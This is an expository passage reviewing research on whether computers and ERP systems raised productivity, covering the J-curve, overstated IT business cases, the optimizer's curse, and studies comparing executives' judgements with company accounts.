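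After 2000, IT investment fell sharply, the technology sector collapsed and a recession followed. Oliner and colleagues recall that many analysts expected productivity growth to slow, but it rose to 2.86% a year. The contribution of IT fell by 0.72 percentage points, and TFP growth in other industries more than made up the difference. One possible reason is that firms were only now benefiting from the computers and reorganisation of the 1990s. Another is cost cutting, since industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the following years. Oliner and colleagues also found that IT capital was linked to differences in productivity growth between industries in the 1990s but not after 2000, which casts doubt on the idea that firms were benefiting from earlier IT investment.

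The acceleration did not last. According to *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2016), manufacturing labour productivity grew more slowly in 2005–14 than in 1996–2004 in 17 of the 20 countries with available data.

Acemoglu and colleagues then challenged the view that computers had resolved Solow's paradox. They compared American manufacturing industries that used IT heavily with the rest of manufacturing. On some measures they found limited evidence that productivity grew faster in the heavy users, but they found none since the late 1990s. Output in those industries had fallen relative to other manufacturing, and where output per worker rose faster, it was because employment fell even more.

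The result is narrower than the title *Return of the Solow Paradox?* suggests. The comparison leaves out services, including the shops, wholesalers and banks that invested heavily in computers. It also compares industries rather than firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt had found that differences between firms mattered more. Still, the result is a reason for caution about sales per employee, the measure executives are usually asked about. An executive in a shrinking industry could correctly forecast higher sales per employee while wrongly expecting IT to bring in more customers.

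### Dynamos and the J-curve

The economic historian Paul David compared computers with the dynamo, which generates electric power. According to a 2007 Econlib post on David's argument, Werner von Siemens invented the dynamo in 1866, but factories did not benefit much until well into the twentieth century. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines, so managers had to place the machines near the shafts. The first factories to adopt electricity often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. Electricity brought major gains about twenty years after factories began to adopt it, when companies built new factories where they could arrange the machines to suit the flow of work.

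David argued that computers would follow the same path. Early users put them into offices designed for paper, and the large gains would come when firms redesigned the work. The analogy is a good reason to expect a delay, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results are consistent with it, but the length of the delay can't be inferred from one earlier technology.

In 1999, Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve Board assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's normal work, and estimated that computers had therefore reduced American growth since the mid-1970s. He estimated that they would add about half a percentage point a year once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought that this overstated the disruption, because mature computer systems also need a lot of support.

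Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a more general version in 2021 and called it the productivity J-curve. They focused on intangible investment, such as training and new procedures, which accounts mostly do not record. While a firm is building these assets, its measured productivity is too low because the accounts include the labor but not the assets it produces. Once the firm starts using them, its measured productivity is too high because they are missing from its recorded capital.

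Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce £100,000 of goods a year. To make better use of software it already owns, it takes five workers off production for three years to redesign its procedures and train their colleagues. Their work is worth as much as the goods they would have made, £500,000 a year, but the accounts treat their pay as an ordinary running cost. After three years the firm has new procedures and skills worth £1.5 million. The five workers return to production, and the new procedures and skills then earn 20% of their value, or £300,000, each year.

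| | Before | Years 1–3 | Year 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Recorded output | £10.0m | £9.5m | £10.3m |
| Recorded output per worker | £100,000 | £95,000 | £103,000 |
| Unrecorded investment | £0 | £0.5m a year | £0 |
| Total output per worker, including unrecorded investment | £100,000 | £100,000 | £103,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 5% and stays there for three years. In year 4 it jumps by 8.4%, from £95,000 to £103,000. The firm's recorded capital and labour are the same throughout, so measured TFP follows the same path and ends 3% above where it started. True TFP never changes. The firm gives up £1.5 million of output to build an asset and then earns a return on it, as it would on a new machine. It recovers the lost output by the end of year 8.

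For the whole economy, the effect depends on whether firms are starting more of these projects than they are finishing. When Oliner and colleagues added IT-related intangible assets to their growth accounts, growth came out higher than in the published figures for 1995–2000, when firms were investing heavily, and lower after 2000, as the J-curve predicts. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel estimated that the American national accounts left out about $1 trillion a year of intangible investment in 2000–03, almost as much as all the business investment the accounts included.

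But Oliner and colleagues had no direct yearly data on intangible investment, so they used a model to calculate it from IT spending, assuming that firms use the two together. Their results show how large the J-curve could be if that assumption is right, but don't test it. The same caution applies to *AI, productivity, and work* (2026), in which Baslandze and colleagues cite the J-curve when they compare executives' views of AI with Solow's paradox.

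### What a delay means for forecasts

The invented firm's executive might have forecast a 3% gain. After two years the accounts show a 5% loss, but the forecast is still correct because the gain comes later. A survey covering three years would measure the firm at its lowest point, and the forecast would look badly wrong. Early disappointing results are therefore weak evidence against a forecast when a firm has to reorganise to get the benefit.

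It is also weak evidence in favour. If the five workers wasted their time and the new procedures were worthless, the accounts for the first three years would be the same, with recorded output of £95,000 per worker. The two firms would differ only in year 4, when one would produce £103,000 per worker and the other would go back to £100,000. The accounts could therefore disprove an executive's forecast of £103,000 by year 4, but not a forecast that the gains would come in time.

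A forecast that gives no date is hard to test, because its defenders can choose among very different lags if the technology disappoints. American industry got its first computer in 1954, and national productivity growth picked up in about 1995, a lag of 41 years. The lag is about 15 years if counted from the spread of personal computers in the early 1980s. Electrification took about 20 years by David's account, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured returns over periods of up to seven years.

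Brynjolfsson's review mentions a survey in which many executives expected IT investments to take as much as five years to pay off. This fits the firm-level estimates quite well, and it suggests that managers who bought computers may have judged the delay better than commentators who looked for quick results in national statistics. The evidence is only suggestive, because the survey and the estimates covered different firms. Separate evidence is needed on what executives later said about their own IT projects.

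Firms also differed widely around these averages. In a study of 138 medical supply wholesalers, William Cron and Marion Sobol found that heavy users of IT tended to be either very strong or very weak performers. This result led to the idea that computers reinforce the management a firm already has, helping well-organised firms and confusing the rest. Paul Strassmann found no correlation between IT spending and return on investment among 38 service companies, because some of the best performers spent heavily and others did not.

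An average return of $2.80 for each dollar spent on computers could mean that every firm earned $2.80, or that four firms in ten earned $7 and the other six earned nothing. In the second case, an executive who forecast the average return for their own firm would have been wrong whichever group it was in.

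## Business cases for IT and executives' later verdicts, 1980s to 2000s

Before a large company buys a computer system, its managers usually write a business case, which forecasts the project's costs and benefits to win approval for it. Once the system is running, executives judge what it delivered. Researchers have surveyed managers about their business cases and executives about their later judgments, but rarely about the same projects.

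### Where the numbers in a business case come from

The British arm of a mobile phone company wanted new call-centre systems so that its staff could solve customers' problems faster and sell them newer services. *Building Better Business Cases for IT Investments* (Ward, Daniel and Peppard, 2007) sets out the company's business case, which gave three benefits a monetary value.

| Expected benefit | Calculation | Value a year |
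|---|---|---|
| Fewer customers leave because of poor service | 1,750 customers × £500 | £875,000 |
| Staff no longer call customers back after a failed service call | 1.5 million calls × £0.46 | £690,000 |
| Service calls cost 20% less to handle | 20% of £1.2 million | £240,000 |
| Total | | £1,805,000 |

The project would cost £945,000 at the start and £80,000 a year afterwards, so on these figures it would pay for itself in less than seven months. The company knew from its records how many calls it made and what they cost, but the 1,750 customers and the 20% saving were forecasts. Even if every benefit had been half as large, the project would have paid for itself in about 14 months. The company would probably have approved it either way, so it had little need for an accurate forecast.

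Managers at some organisations instead calculated the cost first and then looked for enough benefits to justify it. Some stopped once they had enough, leaving out other benefits they could have claimed. A forecast made this way depends more on the system's cost than on what the managers expect from it.

### What managers admit about their forecasts

Ward, Taylor and Bond (1996), in *Evaluation and realisation of IS/IT benefits*, reported a 1994 survey to which sixty British organisations replied. Very few had a thorough process for making sure they got the benefits. Peppard, Ward and Daniel (2007) report in *Managing the Realization of Business Benefits from IT Investments* that the survey covered the 200 largest British companies and that 47% (about 28 of the sixty) admitted to overstating benefits to win approval. In a separate survey from the early 1990s, Kit Grindley found that more than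 eight in ten IT directors called the cost-benefit analyses behind their proposals a fiction.

Ward, Daniel and Peppard surveyed more than 100 European organisations about a decade later. In 96% of them, managers had to write some form of business case to get money for IT. Of the respondents, 69% said they did not adequately quantify the benefits, and 38% believed their approach often led them to overstate the benefits to get funding. The fall from 47% in the earlier survey to 38% isn't good evidence of improvement, because the two surveys covered different organisations and countries. *Managing Benefits from IS/IT Investments* (Ward, De Hertogh and Viaene, 2007) compared the 1994 results with a newer survey in Britain and the Benelux countries, and found that more organisations used formal methods but most could still improve a great deal.

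In the European survey, Ward and colleagues also compared organisations by success. They called an organisation more successful if over half of its projects delivered the expected benefits and its senior managers were satisfied with the value they got from IT.

| | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Often overstated benefits to get funding | 20% | over 50% |
| Thought they quantified benefits adequately | over 50% | under 15% |
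| Checked forecasts against other users of the technology | 45% | 24% |
| Reviewed the benefits afterwards | nearly 70% | under 40% |

The comparison is partly circular, because an organisation that inflates its forecasts will miss them more often even if its systems work as well as anyone else's. The table therefore links inflated forecasts to disappointment, but it does not show that honest forecasters gained more from IT.

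Among the less successful organisations, those that overstated benefits were the least likely to check the results. Studies that rely on company reviews will therefore probably miss many of the worst forecasts.

The survey doesn't show how large the overstatements were, since a manager who added 5% to a forecast would give the same answer as one who doubled it. Ward and Daniel's *Benefits Management* gives a rough indication of how often projects fell short, reporting that 57% of the organisations surveyed got the expected benefits from less than half of their projects.

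### Forecast profits and actual profits

Researchers have studied estimates for capital investments in general, such as new machines, plants and product lines, for longer than they have studied those for IT. In *Fifty years of Research on Accuracy of Capital Expenditure Project Estimates*, Linder (2005) reviewed 25 studies published between 1954 and 2002. Most concern profits and costs rather than productivity, and few of the projects were computer systems, but several of the researchers compared forecasts with results at the same companies.

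Forecasts for individual projects were often far from the outcome. Charles Carter and Bruce Williams surveyed 246 British companies in the 1950s and found that actual earnings differed from planned earnings by more than 50% in nearly three quarters of them. About as many forecasts were too low as too high. The correlation between forecast and actual earnings was only 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, so the forecasts were almost useless for judging which investments would earn the most.

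Forecasts were more accurate on average than for single projects. Erich Helfert examined about 280 projects at three American manufacturers and found that actual profitability was 99%, 77% and 96% of the forecast. At the machinery maker Allis-Chalmers, savings on single projects ranged from 269% below the forecast to 233% above it, but all the projects together saved only 5.6% less than planned.

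The type of project also mattered. Joseph Bower studied 50 projects at one large American company. Cost-cutting projects delivered 10% more than forecast, while expansions of production delivered 60% of the forecast and new products only 10%. Bower thought that the company could estimate savings more easily than future prices and sales. McKinsey had similarly noticed in 1968 that firms could forecast savings on clerks much better than the benefits of newer computer applications. These findings are a reason to trust managers' forecasts of lower costs more than their forecasts of higher revenue.

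Not every study found that forecasts were too optimistic. In a Finnish survey by Jaakko Honko in the 1960s, 75% of 38 industrial companies usually beat their forecasts. But Richard Van Vleck, who surveyed 241 large American companies in the 1970s, found that errors from optimism were nearly three times as common as errors from pessimism, and typically ranged from 5% to 15%. Linder concluded that optimism was a real problem but that fifty years of research had not established its size. Most samples were small, and Linder suspected that companies feared embarrassment if they took part.

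The best-known survey of the 1980s has the same limitation. Stephen Pruitt and Lawrence Gitman wrote to the 500 largest American industrial companies, and 121 replied. Of these, 80% said forecasts of a project's earnings were typically too high, and 43% said forecasts of the initial spending were typically too low. Rasmusen (1992) reports in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* that 37% of the respondents thought the overstatement of revenue was intentional and 36% blamed inexperience. The respondents were finance officers judging proposals, often from other departments, and they did not say how large the errors were.

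Philip Bromiley interviewed staff at American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that some companies kept several sets of forecasts: optimistic ones to motivate junior managers, accurate ones for top management, and cautious ones for bankers. A researcher who asked one of these companies for its forecast could have received any of them.

### IT projects that ran over budget

In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found that 1,471 IT projects cost an average of 27% more than their budgets. One project in six had a much larger overrun, averaging 200%. As an example of a rare but very costly failure, they describe a $5 million IT project at the clothing company Levi Strauss that led to a loss of almost $200 million.

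The worst sixth of the projects adds 200 ÷ 6 = 33 points to the average overrun, which is more than the whole 27%, so the remaining projects must have cost about 8% less than their budgets, on average. A manager who had worked on five or six ordinary projects could honestly believe that the company's budgets were sound. The average overrun would also be a poor forecast for any single project.

The cost overruns don't show whether the systems made firms more productive. Peppard and colleagues describe a bank that spent $10 million on a system to manage its dealings with customers, expecting to keep more customers and sell more products to each. The project finished on time and within budget, and the system met its specification, so it would count as a success in a database of costs. Three years later, few of the benefits had arrived because the bank had not worked out how its staff would need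 to change their work.

A newer study by Flyvbjerg and others covers 5,360 IT projects. According to Percival's summary in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, the study measures risk as the ratio of actual to estimated cost, so it has the same limitation.

### Three reasons forecasts are too high

Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term planning fallacy in 1979 for the habit of forecasting a project from its own plan instead of from the results of similar projects. Managers who make this mistake believe their forecasts, but a plan lists the steps to success and usually leaves out unforeseeable delays and mistakes. They could learn from past projects how much such problems tend to cost.

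Business cases for IT are especially likely to understate or omit costs, because much of the necessary work takes place outside the IT department. Ward and colleagues found that managers usually underestimated the cost of changing how people worked, or left it out. Brynjolfsson and Hitt used this intangible investment to explain why returns on computers took years to appear. RAND's engineers made a similar error, because they could not price equipment they did not yet know they needed.

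In deliberate overstatement, by contrast, the manager knows that the figure is too high. Projects compete for limited funds, and the manager who writes a business case often gains if the project goes ahead. Senior managers can respond by marking all forecasts down. In Pruitt and Gitman's survey, 59% of respondents agreed that decision-makers generally treated forecasts as optimistic and adjusted them. Marking forecasts down protects the company from exaggeration, but it gives honest managers a reason to exaggerate too, since their forecasts are also reduced.

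The optimizer's curse can make a chosen project fall short of its forecast even when the forecasts are honest and unbiased. James Smith and Robert Winkler named the effect in 2006, though finance researchers had described it in the 1970s. Suppose a company is considering ten projects, each of which would raise productivity by 4%. Its forecasts are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall within 3 points of the truth. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 8.6% on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. If the company picks that project, it will gain only 4%.

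These three causes would lead to different errors in the forecasts for projects that companies reject. If managers always exaggerate, those forecasts will be too high as well. If the optimizer's curse is the only cause, they will be too low on average, because random errors pushed many of them down. Companies don't carry out rejected projects, so normally nobody can check these forecasts against results.

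Rasmusen points out that forecasts for adopted projects will look too optimistic even if everybody is honest and competent, because companies do not adopt the projects they undervalued. So although 80% of respondents to Pruitt and Gitman's survey saw overstatement, this does not prove that managers were biased. The admissions that Ward and colleagues collected are better evidence of deliberate overstatement.

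### Correcting a forecast for random error

A company can allow for the optimizer's curse if it knows how similar projects have turned out. Let T be the true gain from a project. Across all projects of the same kind, T has an average of m and a standard deviation of τ. The forecast F is the true gain plus a random error:

F = T + error

The error averages zero, has a standard deviation of σ and is unrelated to T. The best straight-line estimate of T from F passes through the point where both equal their average, m. Its slope is the covariance of T and F, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the variance of F. Since the error is unrelated to T, the covariance is just the variance of T, which is τ². The variance of F is the sum of the variances of its two parts, τ² + σ². This gives

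expected true gain = m + w(F − m), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Rasmusen reaches the same formula by assuming that true gains and errors are both normally distributed. The weight w is the share of the variation in forecasts that comes from real differences between projects.

Suppose the average project raises productivity by 4%, and τ and σ are both 3 points. Then w = 9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 0.5. A project forecast to raise productivity by 10% has an expected true gain of 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7%, and the true gain has about a two-thirds chance of being between 5% and 9%. These estimates depend heavily on how accurate the forecasts are.

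| Standard deviation of forecast errors (σ) | Weight (w) | Expected gain when the forecast is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.9 | 9.4% |
| 3 points | 0.5 | 7.0% |
| 6 points | 0.2 | 5.2% |

The formula raises low forecasts as well as reducing high ones. With τ and σ at 3 points, a forecast of 1% becomes 2.5%.

The formula can also be written as a calibration line, which in the example is expected gain = 2 + 0.5F. The slope is 0.5 even though the forecasts are unbiased. Yotzov and colleagues found a slope of 0.49 for sales forecasts, as one would expect if the real differences between firms were about as large as the errors in their forecasts.

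Managers can reduce σ by testing a system before they buy it for the whole company. Ward and colleagues describe a trial in which the British tour operator Thomson installed an online booking system in a sample of travel agencies for several months. These agencies handled 30% more business on average than similar agencies that still booked by telephone. This is much better evidence than an estimate by the project's sponsor. However, some of the extra business may have come from agencies without the system, and that part of the gain would disappear once every agency had it.

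The correction does not remove the planning fallacy or deliberate overstatement. If forecasts are too high by an average of B points, a company has to subtract B first:

expected true gain = m + w(F − B − m)

With B at 2 points, the 10% forecast in the example implies a gain of 6%. To estimate m, τ, σ and B for the formula, a company needs records of both forecasts and results. Fewer than half of the organisations in the European survey formally assessed the value their IT projects had delivered.

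Without such records, a company can still demand a margin for error. In an example by Rasmusen, a company's existing method is worth 100, new methods are worth 90 on average, and the standard deviations of true values and of estimation errors are both 15. The company should then adopt a new method only if its estimated value is at least 110. Critics in the 1980s complained that American companies demanded forecast returns of 30% or more when their actual returns were below 20%. Rasmusen argues that such a gap can be a sensible response to uncertain forecasts.

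### Executives' verdicts on IT

In mid-1998, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, worked with IBM and the Economist Intelligence Unit to survey executives at large companies around the world. They wrote to 1,500 companies and received 304 replies, one per company. They asked executives to rate 30 possible effects of IT from 1 to 7 and to count only value that the company had already realised, so the ratings measure perceived gains (Kraemer, Tallon and Rieger 1999, *When Context Matters*).

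Tallon, Kraemer and Gurbaxani (2001) sorted companies by their goals for IT in *Executives' Perceptions of the Business Value of Information Technology*. In 31% of companies, executives wanted IT both to make operations more efficient and to win markets, and these executives reported the largest benefits. Another 16% of companies had no clear goals for IT, and their executives reported the smallest benefits. The researchers concluded that clear goals help companies get more from IT, but the same person rated both the goals and the benefits, so enthusiasm for IT could have raised both scores.

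Executives' satisfaction with IT also varied between surveys. Tallon and Kraemer (1999), in *Executives' Perspectives on IT*, reported that most executives in the 1998 survey were satisfied with what they got from IT. But a London School of Economics study of 659 chief executives found that only 25% were satisfied with the performance of their IT investments. Only one in eight of the 1998 respondents was a chief executive, and more than half were vice-presidents or directors. People who approve a system may judge it more favourably than those who answer for the company's results, though the surveys did not test this.

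### Testing verdicts against company accounts

In *Fact or Fiction?*, Tallon and Kraemer (2007) compared executives' opinions of IT with company accounts. They used an earlier survey of North American clients of CSC, a computer services and consulting company. The researchers sent two questionnaires to each client's chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of IT. The CIO answered the one on IT spending and passed the other to a senior business executive, who returned it directly to the researchers. They received both questionnaires from 196 companies, about 80% of which had revenue above $1 billion.

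The business executives rated the contribution of IT from 1 to 10. Twenty questions covered particular activities, such as cutting the time needed to develop new products. Four more covered the company as a whole, with average scores of 6.3 for reducing labour costs, 6.1 for raising profit margins, 5.7 for reducing overheads and 5.3 for increasing market share. Tallon and Kraemer then collected each company's accounts for 1998, the year after the survey.

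In a first model linking the executives' answers to their companies' accounts, executives who saw IT helping in particular activities also gave it more credit for the company's overall results. Companies whose executives gave IT more credit also performed better in the accounts.

The researchers then compared the four company-wide ratings with measures of IT's value that they calculated from accounts and IT budgets, relative to each industry's average. The figures below are partial correlations, which show how closely the two were related after allowing for four measures of company performance, including return on assets, and for several possible sources of bias.

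| Measure from accounts and budgets | Rating: higher margins | Rating: larger market share | Rating: lower labour costs | Rating: lower overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per dollar of IT spending | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Profit per dollar of IT spending | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Market share relative to IT spending | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Sales per employee | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

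All these correlations are statistically significant. The researchers had the value of IT equipment for 129 of the companies, and when they used it in place of IT spending, the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. They concluded that executives' perceptions were "more fact than fiction", but warned against replacing accounts entirely with perceptions.

The relationships are weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. At the highest correlation, 0.40, executives' ratings account for only 16% of the remaining differences in sales per employee. For a correlation of 0.16, the share is less than 3%.

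A correlation also cannot show whether executives judged the size of the gain correctly. Ratings from 1 to 10 don't correspond to fixed percentage gains, so nobody can compare an average of 6.3 with a measured gain. At best, the study shows that executives have some idea of how their companies rank.

### Did executives credit IT for other successes?

An executive who knows that the company is doing well may give IT some of the credit. Suppose that IT raises sales per employee by 1% at each of two companies, and then one wins a large contract and the other loses one. If the first company's executive gives IT an 8 and the other company's executive gives it a 4, the company with higher sales per employee will have the higher rating, although IT helped both equally.

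Tallon and Kraemer tried to rule this out by allowing for company performance, which is the strongest part of their test. But their performance measures relate profit or sales to the company's capital, while sales per employee depends on headcount. A company may have high sales per employee because it hires contractors or owns expensive machines. Its executives can see that it produces a lot with few people and assume that IT is the reason. Allowing for return on assets would remove only part of this effect.

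Executives answered the survey a year before the 1998 accounts, so they could not have based their ratings on those results. But successful companies often remain successful the following year, so the ratings could still reflect earlier results that executives already knew.

Several of the measures are also poor indicators of what IT contributed. A company with sales of $1 billion and IT spending of $20 million has sales of $50 per IT dollar. A similar company that spends $40 million has $25 per IT dollar and looks half as successful, even if its extra spending brought in more than it cost. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated what an additional dollar of computers added to output, which is much closer to the question executives were answering. Tallon and Kraemer acknowledge that ratios can mislead. Poor measures can hide accurate judgments, so the executives may have been better judges than the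 low correlations suggest.

The ratings could be inflated because the CIO chose which business executive received the questionnaire and may have picked a colleague who liked the IT department. Of the eight variables that the researchers used to look for bias, three had a significant effect. Executives gave higher ratings where IT had a strategic role and where the CIO took part in business decisions, and lower ratings where the company treated IT as a cheap utility. Tallon and Kraemer suggest that the CIO's involvement in business decisions may make IT more useful, but executives could also be repeating what their CIO tells them.

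They also surveyed teams of senior executives at seven companies, and 88 of the 140 people replied. Executives at the same company largely agreed about what IT had done for it, so the ratings are less likely to be one person's whim. But colleagues who read the same reports and attend the same meetings can make the same mistake.

Earlier research gives mixed support to managers' judgement. In several studies reviewed by Tallon and Kraemer, managers' ratings of overall company performance agreed well with the accounts. But John Mezias and William Starbuck found large errors in managers' memories of past performance. Overall performance is also easier to judge than the contribution of IT, which the accounts do not record.

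The study did not test forecasts, because its survey excluded benefits that executives still expected. It also did not record what they had expected before the company bought its systems. Executives who rated IT a 6 would look the same in the data whether they had hoped for a 9 or a 3.

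## Enterprise resource planning systems, late 1990s to 2010s

Executives' opinions of IT are hard to check partly because IT covers so many kinds of system. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems are easier to study because thousands of firms bought similar software within a few years and the sellers recorded when each firm bought it and started using it. An ERP system replaces a firm's separate programs for finance, stock, production, orders and staff records with one system that uses a single set of data. When a salesperson enters an order, the system can change the production plan, update the stock records, check the customer's credit and produce the invoice. Firms expected to do less clerical work, hold less stock and make decisions from up-to-date figures.

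ERP systems were expensive and slow to install. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002), in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning*, put the cost of a typical installation at about $15 million, with 16% going to software licences and 60% to consultants. On average, installation took 21 months and the benefits began after 31 months. Some projects went badly wrong. The drug distributor FoxMeyer, which had sales of several billion dollars, went bankrupt and claimed in court that its ERP system was one of the causes.

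### What managers said they expected and got

Jones, Zmud and Clark (*ERP in Practice*, 2008) surveyed managers at American chemical and energy firms three to seven years after installation. The managers rated how important each of 52 possible benefits had been when the firm chose the system, from 1 (not expected) to 5 (a primary objective across the site). They also rated how far the firm had achieved each benefit, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (beyond expectations), with 4 meaning about as much as expected.

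| Benefit | Importance | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Better overall managerial efficiency | 4.19 | 2.69 |
| Better coordination between departments | 4.19 | 3.45 |
| Fewer errors and more reliable data | 4.14 | 3.16 |
| Higher employee productivity | 3.76 | 2.82 |
| Lower labour costs | 3.07 | 2.43 |

None of the 52 benefits reached an average achievement score of 4, so on average the managers thought every benefit had fallen short of expectations. The size of the shortfall is unknown. Subtracting one column from the other would be meaningless, because the first rates importance and the second compares results with expectations. The managers also had to remember what they had expected years earlier, and 47 of the 52 managers worked at two firms.

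Employees at these firms used less than half of the features they knew about. When asked how many of their staff were trying hard to exploit the system, 25 of the 40 managers who answered thought it was no more than 30%. Most of the training had covered how to operate the software, with little on how people's work should change. Training and reorganisation are the same unrecorded costs that managers tended to leave out of business cases for IT.

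Mabert, Soni and Venkataramanan (2003) also found results below expectations. In *Enterprise resource planning*, a study of American manufacturers, they judged that ERP systems had a mixed record of achieving their stated objectives. Some firms had done very well and others had struggled.

Very few firms set a target that anyone could check. *An Extended Framework for Comparing Expectations and Realized Benefits of Enterprise Systems* (Schubert and Williams, 2009) draws on a collection of case studies by Swiss and German universities. Each case has one chapter on why the company wanted the system and another, written after at least a year of use, on whether the company met its objectives. This is close to the design that a test of forecasts needs, but fewer than 10% of the companies had calculated an expected return. Most had only a list of aims, and the managers responsible "felt" whether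 the company had met them. The researchers who wrote the cases interviewed project managers once the system was running, so even the chapter on expectations depends partly on memory.

Small firms may not check whether ERP delivered the benefits they expected. Haddara and Päivärinta, in *Why Benefits Realization from ERP in SMEs Doesn’t Seem to Matter?*, report that firms of all sizes seldom make this comparison. They held 22 interviews in Egypt with staff at four small and medium-sized firms that had installed ERP, and with software sellers and consultants. None of the four firms had formally evaluated its system, although projects often ran over budget and some cost twice as much as planned.

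Interviewees gave several reasons for not measuring the benefits of their ERP systems. They thought the benefits were obvious, and that separating the effect of ERP from everything else that affected sales and costs would take more effort than it was worth. One firm had tried and given up. A project leader at another distrusted such calculations, because anyone could get a return of 200% or 300% by choosing the assumptions. This manager preferred to say that the firm now produced its quarterly accounts in three days instead of a month, but no one had worked out what that improvement in one task was worth. A government agency had helped two of the firms pay for their systems without asking for a report on the benefits.

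Some reports don't distinguish expected benefits from realized ones. *Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems* describes a 1998 study in which Deloitte Consulting interviewed 62 large client firms. One sentence refers to benefits that the firms said they had realized, but the next refers to benefits that "would be realized".

### The Panorama surveys

The most widely quoted figures on disappointing ERP projects come from Panorama Consulting Solutions, an ERP consultancy. *ERP Implementations Exceed Budgets, Schedules* (McCafferty, 2014) reports that in Panorama's survey for 2013, 66% of organisations got half or less of the benefits they had anticipated, compared with 48% in 2010. Over the same period, the share of projects that ran late rose from 61% to 72%, while the share that went over budget fell from 74% to 54%.

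These figures are weak evidence about ERP projects in general. Organisations choose whether to answer a consultancy's survey, and those with a difficult project may be more likely to do so. If half of all ERP projects delivered half or less of their expected benefits, and the organisations behind them were twice as likely to reply, those organisations would make up two thirds of the replies, almost exactly the share that Panorama found. A change in who replied could also explain the rise from 48% to 66%, even if projects had not become worse.

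Panorama also has a financial interest in reporting failure, because organisations that worry about it are more likely to pay for advice. This gives Panorama a reason to ask about failure and publicise it, though the figures may still be accurate. Firms that sell ERP software have the opposite interest and publish success stories.

The figures can also change as others repeat them. Supply Chain 247's *66% of 2013 ERP Implementations Are Only Receiving 50% or Less* first gives 66% as the result for 2013, then for the past four years combined. With each year weighted equally, both could be true only if the share averaged 75% across 2011 and 2012. The article's four-year figures for late and over-budget projects also match McCafferty's figures for 2013 alone, so the four-year label is probably a mistake. The article appeared alongside the profile of a company that sells specialised logistics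 software, and it argues that no single ERP supplier can do everything well.

More than half of the organisations in the 2013 survey were still satisfied with what their software could do and how well it met their needs. If the same organisations answered both questions, at least one in six was satisfied despite getting half or less of the benefits.

There are several likely reasons. The satisfaction question was about the software, and a firm can like its software while blaming itself for missed benefits. A system can also pay for itself without meeting its forecast, as the British phone company's call-centre project could have. The organisations in Panorama's survey took an average of 30 months to recoup the cost of their systems.

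Executives may also judge a project mainly by whether it kept to its plan. In *Enterprise resource planning success*, Peslak (2006) analysed a 2003 survey of finance executives, who generally called their ERP projects moderately successful. Their judgements depended on both cost and time, but more on cost. By that standard, a project that finishes within budget is a success before anyone knows whether the firm is more productive. This would fit the Panorama figures, in which budgets improved while benefits got worse.

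Many firms also bought ERP mainly for reasons other than productivity. Only 15% of the organisations in Panorama's survey gave better business performance as the main reason, and 11% wanted to replace an old system. A retailer in Haddara and Päivärinta's study changed systems because its network of tills kept failing. It could be satisfied with tills that worked, whether or not its sales per employee rose.

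### What company accounts showed

Hitt and colleagues used sales records from SAP, the German company that dominated the ERP market. The records covered every licence for its main ERP product that its American arm sold between 1986 and 1998, and the researchers matched them to the financial accounts of about 350 buyers. The buyers had about 31% higher sales per employee than other listed American companies, after adjusting for size, industry and year.

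Most of that difference arose from the kind of firm that bought ERP rather than from greater efficiency. The buyers were mostly large companies with a lot of equipment, and would have had high sales per employee without ERP. Hitt and colleagues fitted a production function to compare firms with the same labour and capital, and found that the buyers produced only 4.2% more value added. Allowing for how many computers the firms owned reduced this to 2.7%.

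The researchers also compared results before, during and after installation among buyers only. The figures below are differences in logarithms multiplied by 100, which are close to percentages when small.

| Measure | Change when installation starts | Further change when it is complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +23.0 | +16.3 | +39.3 |
| Value added, allowing for labour and capital | +3.6 | −4.7 | −1.1 |
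| Output, allowing for labour, capital and materials | +2.4 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Stock market value, allowing for assets | +6.3 | +1.6 | +7.9 |

Productivity rose during installation and fell when the project was complete, whereas Hitt and colleagues had predicted that it would fall during installation and stay low for a while afterwards. They suggested that firms were already using parts of the system before they declared the project finished, and that maintenance then used up some of the gain. Neither change is statistically significant in this sample. Among the largest companies, where the researchers could also account for computers, the fall at completion was 6.9 and significant.

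Hitt and colleagues had too few observations after installation to see whether productivity recovered. Andrew McAfee tracked delivery times at a single high-tech factory that installed ERP. Performance fell immediately after the system went live, then improved substantially after several months. This dip is consistent with the productivity J-curve, although a factory can also slow down simply because its staff are learning new software.

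The increase of 39.3 log points in sales per employee equals a rise of 48%, which is too large to be the effect of office software. The equation controlled for year and industry but not for each firm's usual level of productivity, so it partly compared different firms rather than the same firms over time. The companies that installed ERP first may already have had higher sales per employee. The other rows have the same problem.

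The stock market's response is a forecast by investors, so it doesn't belong with the measured gains. The market value of firms rose by 6.3 when installation began and by a further 1.6 when it finished. Hitt and colleagues concluded that investors had priced in most of the expected benefit at the start, leaving out about a fifth because the project might fail.

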